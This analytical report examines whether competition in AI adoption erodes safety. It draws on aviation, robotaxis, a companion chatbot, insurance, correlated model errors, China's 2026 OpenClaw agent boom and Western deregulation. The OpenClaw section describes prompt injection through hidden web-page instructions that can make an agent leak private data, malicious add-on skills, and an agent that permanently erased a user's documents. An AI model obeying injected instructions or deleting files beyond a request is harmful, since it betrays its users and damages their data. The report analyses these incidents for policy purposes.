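Those who hold the opposite view, that buyers punish whoever deploys a dangerous product first, often begin with the de Havilland Comet. This British aircraft carried the first paying jet passengers on 2 May 1952, more than six years before the Boeing 707 entered service. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people on board. The British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

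Investigators put a whole Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, counting those it had already made. Repeated stretching had cracked the metal near the corner of a cabin opening. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights.

De Havilland did test its cabin. In 1953 it pressurised a section about 16,000 times before it cracked, which suggested many years of safe service. But engineers had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure to check its strength. That stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in aircraft in service. No airline could have seen this fault in the test, and de Havilland itself misread the evidence.

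A redesigned Comet crossed the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before Pan Am's first 707 service. De Havilland built 114 Comets, while Boeing sold more than 800 civil 707s. The accidents set de Havilland back four years and erased most of its lead, and it shared what it had learned with its American competitors. But the 707 was also faster and carried roughly twice as many passengers, so it might have outsold the Comet even if no Comet had crashed.

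Studies of later crashes suggest that passengers punish airlines only mildly. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that a serious accident lowered an American airline's share price by about 1% on average, much less than the accident cost society. Before the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, accidents had little or no effect on ticket sales, and the evidence of an effect afterwards was weak. Regulators and lawsuits probably did more than passengers to make flying safe.

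### Robotaxis and a companion chatbot

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was racing Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to offer rides in driverless cars. On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not properly told officials about the dragging. Cruise stopped all its driverless services, its chief executive resigned, and it later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo kept its permits, and by April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

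Waymo could also offer evidence of its safety. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo supplied the mileage data, but insurance claims are harder to manipulate than a company's own description of its accidents.

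The race between these two companies therefore rewarded the safer one, but riders had little to do with it. The injured woman was not a customer, and the state closed Cruise's service before its customers had a chance to leave. The permit system let one office stop a company within weeks, and Cruise's lack of candour gave that office a reason to do so. General Motors also wanted to save money, since Cruise had lost about $3.5 billion in 2023 alone.

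Punishment came much more slowly to Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play invented characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother sued in October, and other families followed. The company did not stop open-ended conversations for users under 18 until November 2025, 21 months after the boy's death.

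Character.AI declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December, the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason for its collapse. Google had hired back both founders in August 2024, in a licensing deal worth about $2.7 billion that let investors sell their shares. This meant that many of the people who had profited from the rapid launch were paid two months before the first of these lawsuits.

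The company still reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025. Many were teenagers who enjoyed the conversations, often without their parents' knowledge. A fall of more than 95% in a company's value may frighten other start-ups, but a founder who expects to sell within two years could conclude that the risk is worth taking.

### What buyers notice

Buyers in these cases reacted to faults they could see and losses they had to bear. An airline that lost an aircraft lost its own property and passengers, and it could read the official inquiry. Binance's $6.3 billion loss was too large for its directors to overlook. Before those losses, the same airlines had bought an aircraft with a fatal fault, and Binance had loosened its permissions. A software customer can compare price and features in an afternoon, but has no practical way to find out how many of the last thousand code changes a person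 read.

Firms gain least from safety when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. The pedestrian in San Francisco and the parents in Florida had not chosen the product. They depended on a regulator, which took three weeks, and on the courts, which took years.

A buyer may also demand proof of the wrong thing. Hospitals and banks often send software suppliers long security questionnaires, which are good for finding out whether a supplier encrypts its data. But a hospital won't learn from one whether a model works equally well for every group of patients unless it asks and the supplier has measured it.

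### Whether distrust slows adoption

The evidence mostly suggests that low trust in AI does not hold back its use, and that suppliers can grow without earning trust first. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, trust had fallen while use had grown.

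Programmers show the same pattern. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share of respondents who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who distrusted the accuracy of the results rose from 31% to 46%. A programmer can distrust a tool and still find it useful, because running the code quickly exposes many of its mistakes.

That explanation applies only to people who check AI's output. Two thirds of the employees using AI in Gillespie and colleagues' survey said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes at work. Some may feel they have to use AI, since a clerk whose colleagues process twice as many files with it cannot easily refuse.

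People do turn away from machines after watching them make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had volunteers bet on forecasts by a person or by a statistical formula. Those who had seen the formula make errors were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. This distrust is a clumsy safeguard because it can drive people to a worse alternative, and it gives suppliers a reason to hide errors as well as to prevent them.

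American companies that don't use AI seldom give distrust as the main reason. In the Census Bureau's business surveys, the most common reason by far is that AI doesn't apply to their work. Distrust probably matters more where a buyer is responsible for harm to others, as a hospital is, and where it can turn AI down without losing much.

### Insurers and certificates

Insurers can check what ordinary buyers can't, and they pay when they are wrong. American fire insurers used that position in the 1890s to make builders install safe wiring, and some people hope insurers will do the same for AI. So far, some insurers sell cover for AI risks with conditions, and others refuse to cover them.

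In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm from generative AI in general liability policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Berkley's version applied to almost any use of AI by the policyholder.

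An AI exclusion leaves the whole cost with the company, which could make a well-funded company more careful. But no underwriter will ask a company with an exclusion whether a person reviews its chatbot's answers, and if the company goes bankrupt, its victims may get nothing.

Other insurers do set conditions. The German reinsurer Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of some AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out if an AI system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, has written a safety standard for AI agents, has auditors test agents against it, and offers insurance for those that pass. This is close to what William Merrill's laboratory did with switches, and a company that pays for failures has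 a strong reason not to pass a bad agent. But these policies cover very few of the companies that use AI, and suppliers can do without one.

Certificates without insurance behind them are more common but provide less assurance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. The auditor checks the management system, not the accuracy of any particular model. A company with a good process is probably less likely to act recklessly, but de Havilland also had good processes. The company seeking the certificate usually pays the auditor, which loses nothing directly if the product later fails.

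The exclusions have a sound reason. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI went wrong, but not a fault at an AI supplier that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies a policy that pays $1 million, and each company has a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects 10 claims a year and will almost never see more than 25, so $25 million in reserve is enough. If all 1,000 companies rent the same model and fail only when it does, the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the $1 billion year would ruin the second insurer. Fire insurers also feared that whole cities would burn, but bad wiring in one mill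 rarely started a fire in another town.

### Careful firms that fail together

Testing by each adopter does less to prevent a shared failure than it appears to. Imagine that 100 insurers each try the same rented model on 1,000 old claims before using it. The model has a fault that makes it mishandle one claim in 10,000. The chance that one insurer's trial includes such a claim is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

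About 90 of the insurers will therefore see nothing wrong. The other ten or so will typically see one strange decision, with no sign of a pattern, and have little reason to tell their competitors. If the 100 insurers had pooled their trials, they would almost certainly have found the fault, probably with about ten examples to study. Instead they all deploy the model, and if they handle 10 million claims a year between them, it mishandles 1,000. Every insurer ran a reasonable test, and a customer comparing them would have no reason to prefer one over another.

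A fault that stays dormant until some event sets it off is worse, because testing on old claims will not find it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The affected organisations had taken care to buy well-regarded protection and keep it up to date. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers one at a time.

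CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the following months, almost the same as before. Replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and risky, and a competitor's update might fail too. A supplier that many firms depend on may therefore face less market discipline than a smaller one, although its mistakes do far more harm.

Buying from two AI suppliers protects a firm less against errors than it would if their models failed independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

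This also weakens the new form of review at the software company that He and colleagues followed. By the end of their study, AI tools wrote about 90% of its pull requests and reviewed about 84% of them. A model often misses the kinds of mistakes that similar models tend to make.

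## China's adoption drive and the OpenClaw boom of 2026

China's central government has set a national timetable for adopting AI, whereas most countries let companies decide how quickly to adopt it. Chinese provinces and cities compete to show that they are keeping to the timetable. In spring 2026, some cities subsidised the use of OpenClaw, an AI agent, while national security agencies were warning the public about it.

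### The AI Plus plan

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI Plus" plan on 26 August 2025. The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods (including work, schools and healthcare), public administration and international cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

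It did not define penetration. Smart devices include AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars and wearables, and many people will acquire one by replacing an old phone. The target is harder to meet for agents. The Wire China, a business magazine, says the 70% target depends on how many enterprises in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing have put agents into their workflows. Like the industry ministry's count of manufacturers that use AI, such a measure would not distinguish light use from heavy use.

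*China's next five-year bet on AI* (Arcesati) treats the percentages as signals of where Beijing wants Communist Party officials and companies to focus. Local officials' incentives therefore matter more than the exact figures. Higher Party bodies appoint and promote local leaders, so a mayor's career depends partly on results that superiors can see. The State Council asked every region for "tangible results" and for model projects that others could copy. A later manufacturing plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. A city can announce a subsidy or pilot project within weeks, whereas preventing a data leak gives it nothing to show superiors.

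*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how provinces and cities already competed for talent and investment in favoured industries. Beijing added urgency. Huo Fupeng, an official at a centre under the state planning commission, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use (Xinhua, *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors*, 2025).

In the plan, the State Council also asks officials to guard against opaque models, biased algorithms and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency procedures, with stricter management where the risk is higher. Officials are to use AI to assess threats to employment and steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. But the State Council also wants better systems for tolerating trial and error in new applications. The numerical targets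 all concern adoption, so an official who raises adoption while checking very little can still report success.

### What OpenClaw does to a computer

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawd. It is open source, so anyone can download and modify it. The user types an instruction, often in a messaging app, and a large language model works out the steps. OpenClaw then carries them out by opening files, running commands and sending messages, even while the user is asleep. Chinese users nicknamed it the lobster, after its logo, and called setting one up "raising a lobster".

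OpenClaw needs broad access to a computer to do all this, so it can delete files if it misunderstands a request. The Wire China interviewed a Shanghai consultant named Luo, who had asked QClaw, Tencent's version of OpenClaw, to sort his files into two folders. QClaw permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports he had written for clients.

Strangers can misuse this access too. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page. An agent that reads the page cannot reliably distinguish them from its owner's wishes, so it may send private data to the attacker. Users also install add-ons called skills, which other people write. The security company Snyk found critical security problems in 13% of the skills on two popular download sites. If a user picked ten skills at random, the chance of getting at least one of these would be

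$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%$$

A user who installs many skills runs a substantial risk, even though people don't pick skills at random and popular ones may be safer than obscure ones.

Many owners also left their agents open to the internet. In February 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard found more than 40,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw, apparently more in China than anywhere else, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The company judged 63% of the copies it observed to be vulnerable, and attackers could have run their own commands on 12,812 of them.

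OpenClaw also changed too quickly for most users to check each update before the next arrived. 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) counts 106 stable versions in 230 days, about one every two days. Frequent updates can fix flaws sooner, but each can also introduce new ones.

### Companies and cities join the rush

At the end of January, the United States had more visible OpenClaw installations than any other country, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. By mid-March, SecurityScorecard counted about 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

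China has about four times as many people as the United States, so SecurityScorecard's figures work out to roughly 60 copies of OpenClaw per million people in China and more than 140 per million in the United States. The count probably also misses agents that an internet scan can't reach. 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026) reports that QClaw alone passed several million users within a week of starting its trial in March. SecurityScorecard's figures are better evidence of how suddenly Chinese use grew than of how many people used OpenClaw.

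Chinese technology companies hurried to offer their own versions. ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu each released one, and Tencent offered three, from separate teams. 钛媒体's *小龙虾，散场了* describes a long queue on 6 March outside Tencent's building in Shenzhen, where engineers were installing the software for visitors. A programmer in Beijing turned installation into a business with more than 100 staff and 7,000 orders. Steinberger told Bloomberg that some American companies might fire people for using OpenClaw, whereas many Chinese companies might fire them for not using it. He had an interest in making his software sound indispensable, but his remark fits accounts of workers and companies afraid of missing out.

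Local governments offered money at the same time, on terms reported by Nikkei Asia in an article republished by KrASIA. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, offered companies up to 2 million yuan a year (about $290,000) to buy or build products based on OpenClaw, and prizes of up to 1 million yuan for the best applications. On 14 March it held an OpenClaw conference with Moonshot AI, whose engineers installed the software for free. A high-tech zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan for open-source AI projects such as OpenClaw. It also promoted companies made up of one person and some AI agents, at a time of widespread worry about unemployment. Changshu offered free installation and training, and Wuxi also announced subsidies.

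An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of these policies simply followed the trend. Her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and would soon have its own OpenClaw policy, although the province had little AI industry. "But you have to talk about AI all the time," she said, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind." A year earlier her government had pushed DeepSeek's model just as hard, but by March 2026 it mostly used ByteDance's Doubao.

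The firms Choi and colleagues describe rush because the first to deploy keeps more of the market. Longgang may have hoped to attract companies that would stay, but the official in the eastern province described the reward as not looking slow to her superiors. Whether officials look slow depends on what other cities announce, so they can feel pressure to act even if they expect no commercial gain.

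### Warnings during the boom

The table compares the push for adoption with the official warnings. Most of the warning dates come from AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The April entry comes from the research firm Trivium China (2026).

| 2026 | Push for adoption | Warning or rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | – | The industry ministry's vulnerability database reports fairly high risks in some versions of OpenClaw |
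| Mid-March | Longgang, Hefei and Changshu offer subsidies or free installation | The national cyber emergency team warns of prompt injection, misread instructions, malicious add-ons and known flaws |
| Late March | – | The state security ministry publishes a "safe lobster farming manual", and cyber authorities issue advice for users and companies |
| 21 April | The State Council encourages the use of AI programming tools, which Trivium reads as a nudge to state firms to adopt agents | – |
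| 8 May | Three national agencies list 19 uses for agents | The same document proposes controls that depend on risk |

The March warnings reached a wide audience. More than a million people viewed the manual's topic on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times. Regulators also barred employees of government agencies and state-owned companies from installing OpenClaw, but gave other users only advice. Several schools banned it too.

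Tencent, Huawei and other companies built versions that ran on Chinese models, so data stayed on the user's machine or on servers in China. This eased Beijing's worry about data going abroad, but it didn't help people like Luo, who lost his files to a Chinese version. Running the agent in the cloud, away from the user's files, protects better against that kind of accident. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) reports that Baidu did this, and that engineers at ByteDance's cloud business warned that a cloud version still needs strict isolation and activity logs.

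### The national rules on agents

China's internet regulator, planning commission and industry ministry issued joint opinions on AI agents on 8 May. The opinions promote 19 uses, including factory scheduling, credit checks, medical diagnosis and drafting court documents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the text and sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

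The agencies want developers to distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with permission, and those it may make alone. Users must be able to know what an agent decides and have the final word. For sensitive sectors, regulators will determine where companies may use agents and can require them to register, test and recall products. The agencies rely mainly on companies' own assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents for office work and entertainment, which they consider lower-risk.

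Luo's accident happened during office work, the category with the lighter controls. Sorting documents is a low-risk task, but the risk also depends on the agent's permissions, and an agent with access to the whole computer can do serious damage. The rules on decisions could cover this if a program had to ask before permanently deleting a file, but the opinions leave most such details to later standards.

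By March a national standards committee had drafted a guide to installing, running and removing OpenClaw safely. The committee later published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

### Why the boom ended

The national rules on agents arrived after the rush had begun to fade. Weekly downloads of OpenClaw through the software distribution service NPM peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and were back to their pre-boom level by the end of August, according to 虎嗅网. Monthly visits on GitHub, where developers share code, also fell, from about 28.8 million at the April peak to under 10 million. Both measures cover users worldwide.

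Capelouto reports that the hype around OpenClaw faded in China mainly because the software was hard to use and the tokens it consumed were expensive (*OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, 2026). By September the United States again had more copies running than China. 凤凰网 adds that an agent could fail when a web page or document changed its format, and that many people spent longer adjusting their agent than doing the work by hand would have taken. Worry about leaks and malicious commands also put some people off.

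People who had sold OpenClaw installations began charging to remove it and to recover deleted files, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 31 August Steinberger's team released a rebuilt version with easier installation and new safety features, but most casual users had already left. On 24 September Tencent announced that it would close QClaw on 24 December and let customers move their data to WorkBuddy, its product for office workers.

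This is roughly what Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion would suggest, since subsidies can get a tool installed but cannot make it useful in a particular job. It also means the fall in use is weak evidence that regulators brought the danger under control. Chinese warnings can't explain a worldwide decline in downloads. The warnings may help explain why China lost its lead over the United States, but Chinese users may also have included more beginners, who were more likely to give up.

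### Did local rivalry outrun safety?

The sequence of events is the best evidence that it did. Longgang held its conference five weeks after the industry ministry's database published its first warning, and other cities offered subsidies in the same weeks as the emergency team's warning. The official in the eastern province said fear of falling behind was one reason for such policies. Cities had no comparable reward for waiting until the standards committee finished its guide.

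But this is not a clear case of erosion, because OpenClaw was new and China had no national standard for agents that the cities could have abandoned. The danger, as with the first electric wiring, was that a rush would spread the technology before anyone had written the rules. The subsidies probably put unsafe software on more computers, but how many more is unknown, since many people were installing it anyway and some paid for installation themselves.

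In the central agencies' favour, they acted quickly. The national opinions came three months after the first warning, whereas American officials took decades to write a full code against electric shock. Visible harm doesn't fully explain this speed, since the ministry's database carried a warning about flaws in the software on 5 February, a month before the queue at Tencent. Engineers can find a flaw before anyone uses it to steal data. Later warnings and guidance could also draw on reports of lost files and leaked data. The OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) describes leaks, fraud and attackers taking control of systems, though in an AI-generated summary that gives little idea of the scale of these incidents.

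The early measures came quickly, but most only asked users to be careful, and most users had no practical way to inspect a skill for malware. The binding measures covered state employees, over whom the government had direct authority. The central agencies therefore corrected the uses that were most dangerous from the state's point of view, while private users depended on suppliers' settings and their own caution. Judging by the dates, I think local rivalry got ahead of safety measures in March. This lasted only a few weeks in government offices but longer among the public.

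Before China's rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the custom agents that users had created in their Doubao and Qwen apps, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rules ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. Regulators softened several other requirements before finalizing the rules, so companies' interests still had some weight. But the binding deadline led two of the largest companies in China's adoption race to give up a popular kind of product at the same time, and neither could gain by keeping it while the other complied.

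### Who paid for the mistakes

Luo lost his own files, but his clients may have suffered too if he couldn't deliver their reports. An agent that leaks a company's accounts can harm employees and customers who never chose to install it. Longgang and Hefei subsidized adoption but did not have to pay for leaked data, so they carried little of the risk.

Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different conclusions about who was liable for harm from AI. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on fault, platform liability and the burden of proof (MLex, *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open*, 2026). The guidance relies on existing laws and came six months after the boom. It could make suppliers more careful next time, provided victims can show which program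 caused their loss. That is easy to show for a deleted folder but much harder for a password that a malicious skill copied weeks before a thief used it.

A user can remove OpenClaw and change every password in an afternoon, but can't take back data that someone has already copied. Tencent's QClaw customers could move their conversations to WorkBuddy and get refunds because QClaw was still mostly an experiment. A hospital that had reorganised its appointments around an agent would find it harder to stop using it.

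### Singer's warning about success

Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the plan could fail through lack of money, technical problems or wasteful competition between local governments. The OpenClaw subsidies fit the last of these, since several cities paid to promote a tool that many people abandoned within six months. But Singer thinks success could be more dangerous, because rapid adoption could disrupt society faster than even an adaptable authoritarian state could manage.

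Singer's main example is graduates. A student chooses a degree at 18, and AI may have transformed the field by the time they finish at 22, or at 25 after a postgraduate course. China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, has long given young people from poor families a way to move up. If good results no longer lead to good jobs, the Party faces discontent among people who did what it asked of them. He also mentions emotional dependence on AI companions and terrorists' misuse of open-weight models.

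On this argument, agents could cause harm even if safety standards didn't fall and every agent worked as its maker intended, because the harm would come from how many employers used agents and how quickly. Stricter product tests would not help much. The government would have to slow adoption in some occupations, retrain people, or support them while they looked for other work.

Rivalry between Chinese cities gives each one a reason to adopt AI faster than would suit the country as a whole. A city that attracts an AI company collects its taxes and can report its success, while the graduates whose jobs disappear may live anywhere in China. Hefei, for example, promotes one-person companies, but the same agents that let an unemployed graduate start a business could also let an established company hire fewer graduates.

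Beijing has some means of responding. The State Council wrote employment risks into the plan, and Singer reports a rumour that the planning commission was preparing a large study of AI and jobs. In 2025 technology companies had to switch off some AI functions across the country for four days during the gaokao to prevent cheating. That shows impressive control, but bringing back thousands of junior jobs after employers have reorganised their work would be much harder. New kinds of work may also appear, as Singer accepts.

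Judging by OpenClaw, such disruption may take longer than the official targets imply, because installing an agent was far easier than delegating work to it. A more reliable agent could shorten that delay, and it would also give officials less warning than they had with OpenClaw. Officials can identify faulty software from a vulnerability database, but they can't tell from a few months of hiring figures whether AI, a weak economy or something else has left a graduate without work.

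## Governments that loosen AI rules to speed adoption

Chinese cities competed for AI mostly by paying people to use it. Governments elsewhere that want faster adoption have more often postponed safety rules or tried to remove them.

Loosening a rule has a wider effect than one firm's decision to cut corners. An insurer's rivals can keep their clerks even if it stops having its own clerks review refusals. But if the government drops a rule requiring a clerk's signature, every insurer can stop these reviews at once, and a careful insurer loses its protection against cheaper rivals.

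Governments can also race each other to loosen AI rules. If two countries compete for AI investment by repeatedly asking slightly less of companies than the other does, both could end up with weak rules and the same share of investment as before. How far this goes depends on which companies can leave. A developer can train a model almost anywhere, but an insurer that sells policies to Germans must follow German rules wherever its head office is, so AI developers can threaten to leave more credibly than most adopters can. A government that worries about adoption instead fears that its companies will stay and fall behind foreign ones.

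### Trading safety for a lead

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. The idea holds only if early speed leads to a lasting advantage, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri's strongest evidence is against the first premise, that a lead in AI lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed because computing became cheaper, many developers published their models, and researchers took what they knew to new employers. A country that dropped its rules to get ahead would therefore still face the risks long after it lost the lead.

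Suppose that looser rules bring a benefit of $b$ a year for the $T$ years that the lead lasts, and cause harm of $h$ a year for the $S$ years that careless systems stay in use. The trade pays only if

$$bT > hS$$

If the benefit is 3 for each year of lead and the harm is 1 for each of ten years of use, all invented values, a one-year lead brings a benefit of 3 and a total harm of 10. A fifteen-year lead would bring a benefit of 45 with the same harm.

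### How long a lead in adoption lasts

Abiri's main objection is much weaker for a diffusion race. Abiri is writing about the frontier, where rivals catch up in months, but a lead in adoption could plausibly last fifteen years because rivals would have to train people and reorganise work to catch up. American industries led Japanese ones in computer use for at least that long. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* adds that data from factories and robots may give China an advantage that grows with use.

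But whatever makes a lead in AI adoption last also makes the harm from careless adoption last. A hospital that has rebuilt its appointments around an AI system will keep the system's faults as well as its benefits. If the lead and the careless systems both last fifteen years, whether loosening the rules is worthwhile depends on how the yearly benefit compares with the yearly harm.

Looser rules are also unlikely to produce this kind of lead. In Ding's theory, the lead comes from training engineers, and safety rules do little to hold that back. Waiving a test can get a product installed sooner, but people may not keep using it. Many of those who installed OpenClaw had abandoned it within six months.

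A country can also gain from adopting AI without leading its rivals. A clinic that saves its doctors an hour a day benefits even if foreign clinics save the same hour. This is a good reason to remove rules that obstruct useful systems, whatever rivals are doing. The case for loosening a rule then depends on Abiri's second premise, that the rule slows adoption.

### Three sets of changes

Official texts usually give several reasons for a change. The table separates those reasons from what each government did.

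| | Reasons given | Change made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, order of December 2025 | A race with adversaries, adoption, the cost of complying with 50 states' rules | Federal lawsuits against state AI laws and threats to withhold money | State laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them |
| European Union, regulation of July 2026 | Late technical standards, the cost of compliance | High-risk duties postponed by 12 or 16 months, two new bans | The delay is in force, and the bans took effect on 2 December |
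| South Korea, law in force since January 2026 | Confusion and burden for companies, industrial growth | Most investigations and fines deferred for at least a year | The grace period lasts until 22 January 2027 or later |

### The United States: fighting the states' rules

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, aimed for global dominance in AI. It also identified slow adoption as a problem, especially in large, established organisations, and called for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. However, it attributed slow adoption partly to a lack of clear standards for governance and risk, which is an argument for some rules.

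The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt also failed in Congress shortly before Trump acted alone by executive order (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

Trump wrote in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except in some areas, including child safety.

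The main example in President Trump's executive order against state AI laws was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI. The law covers developers as well as companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Colorado had already postponed it from February to June 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's direct effect on safety standards was small. But it threatened to withhold federal broadband money, and a state that needed the money might hesitate to pass new AI laws.

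Drafts in Congress would go further, but they would also add federal duties. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Read literally, this would still let states regulate how an insurer uses a model. In return, the largest developers would be audited twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little to address advanced AI.

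By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A national law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced, but a government that removed state laws first and then failed to agree on a national one would leave a gap in regulation.

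### The European Union: a delay with a loophole

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on uses it classes as high-risk. These include hiring, school admissions and credit checks, along with AI safety components in products such as lifts. The duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028.

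The reasons given for the delay are practical. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the law. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar account. The explanation is credible because companies complying without the standards would have had to guess what would satisfy an inspector.

Competition probably played a part too. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned the European Commission in 2024 that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. The following February the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. Lawmakers needed a delay because the standards were late, and worries about competitiveness help to explain why they also made some duties lighter.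 For example, companies that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it, only to take measures to support that knowledge.

European Digital Rights, a network of civil-rights groups, was among the proposal's opponents, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). People who apply for jobs or loans have the most to lose from the delay. They don't choose the software that assesses them, and rejected applicants can seldom tell whether the software was unfair.

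Some effects of the delay could continue after it ends. A supplier that puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.) Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major improvements afterwards. Software usually changes quickly, so many of these exemptions may not last long.

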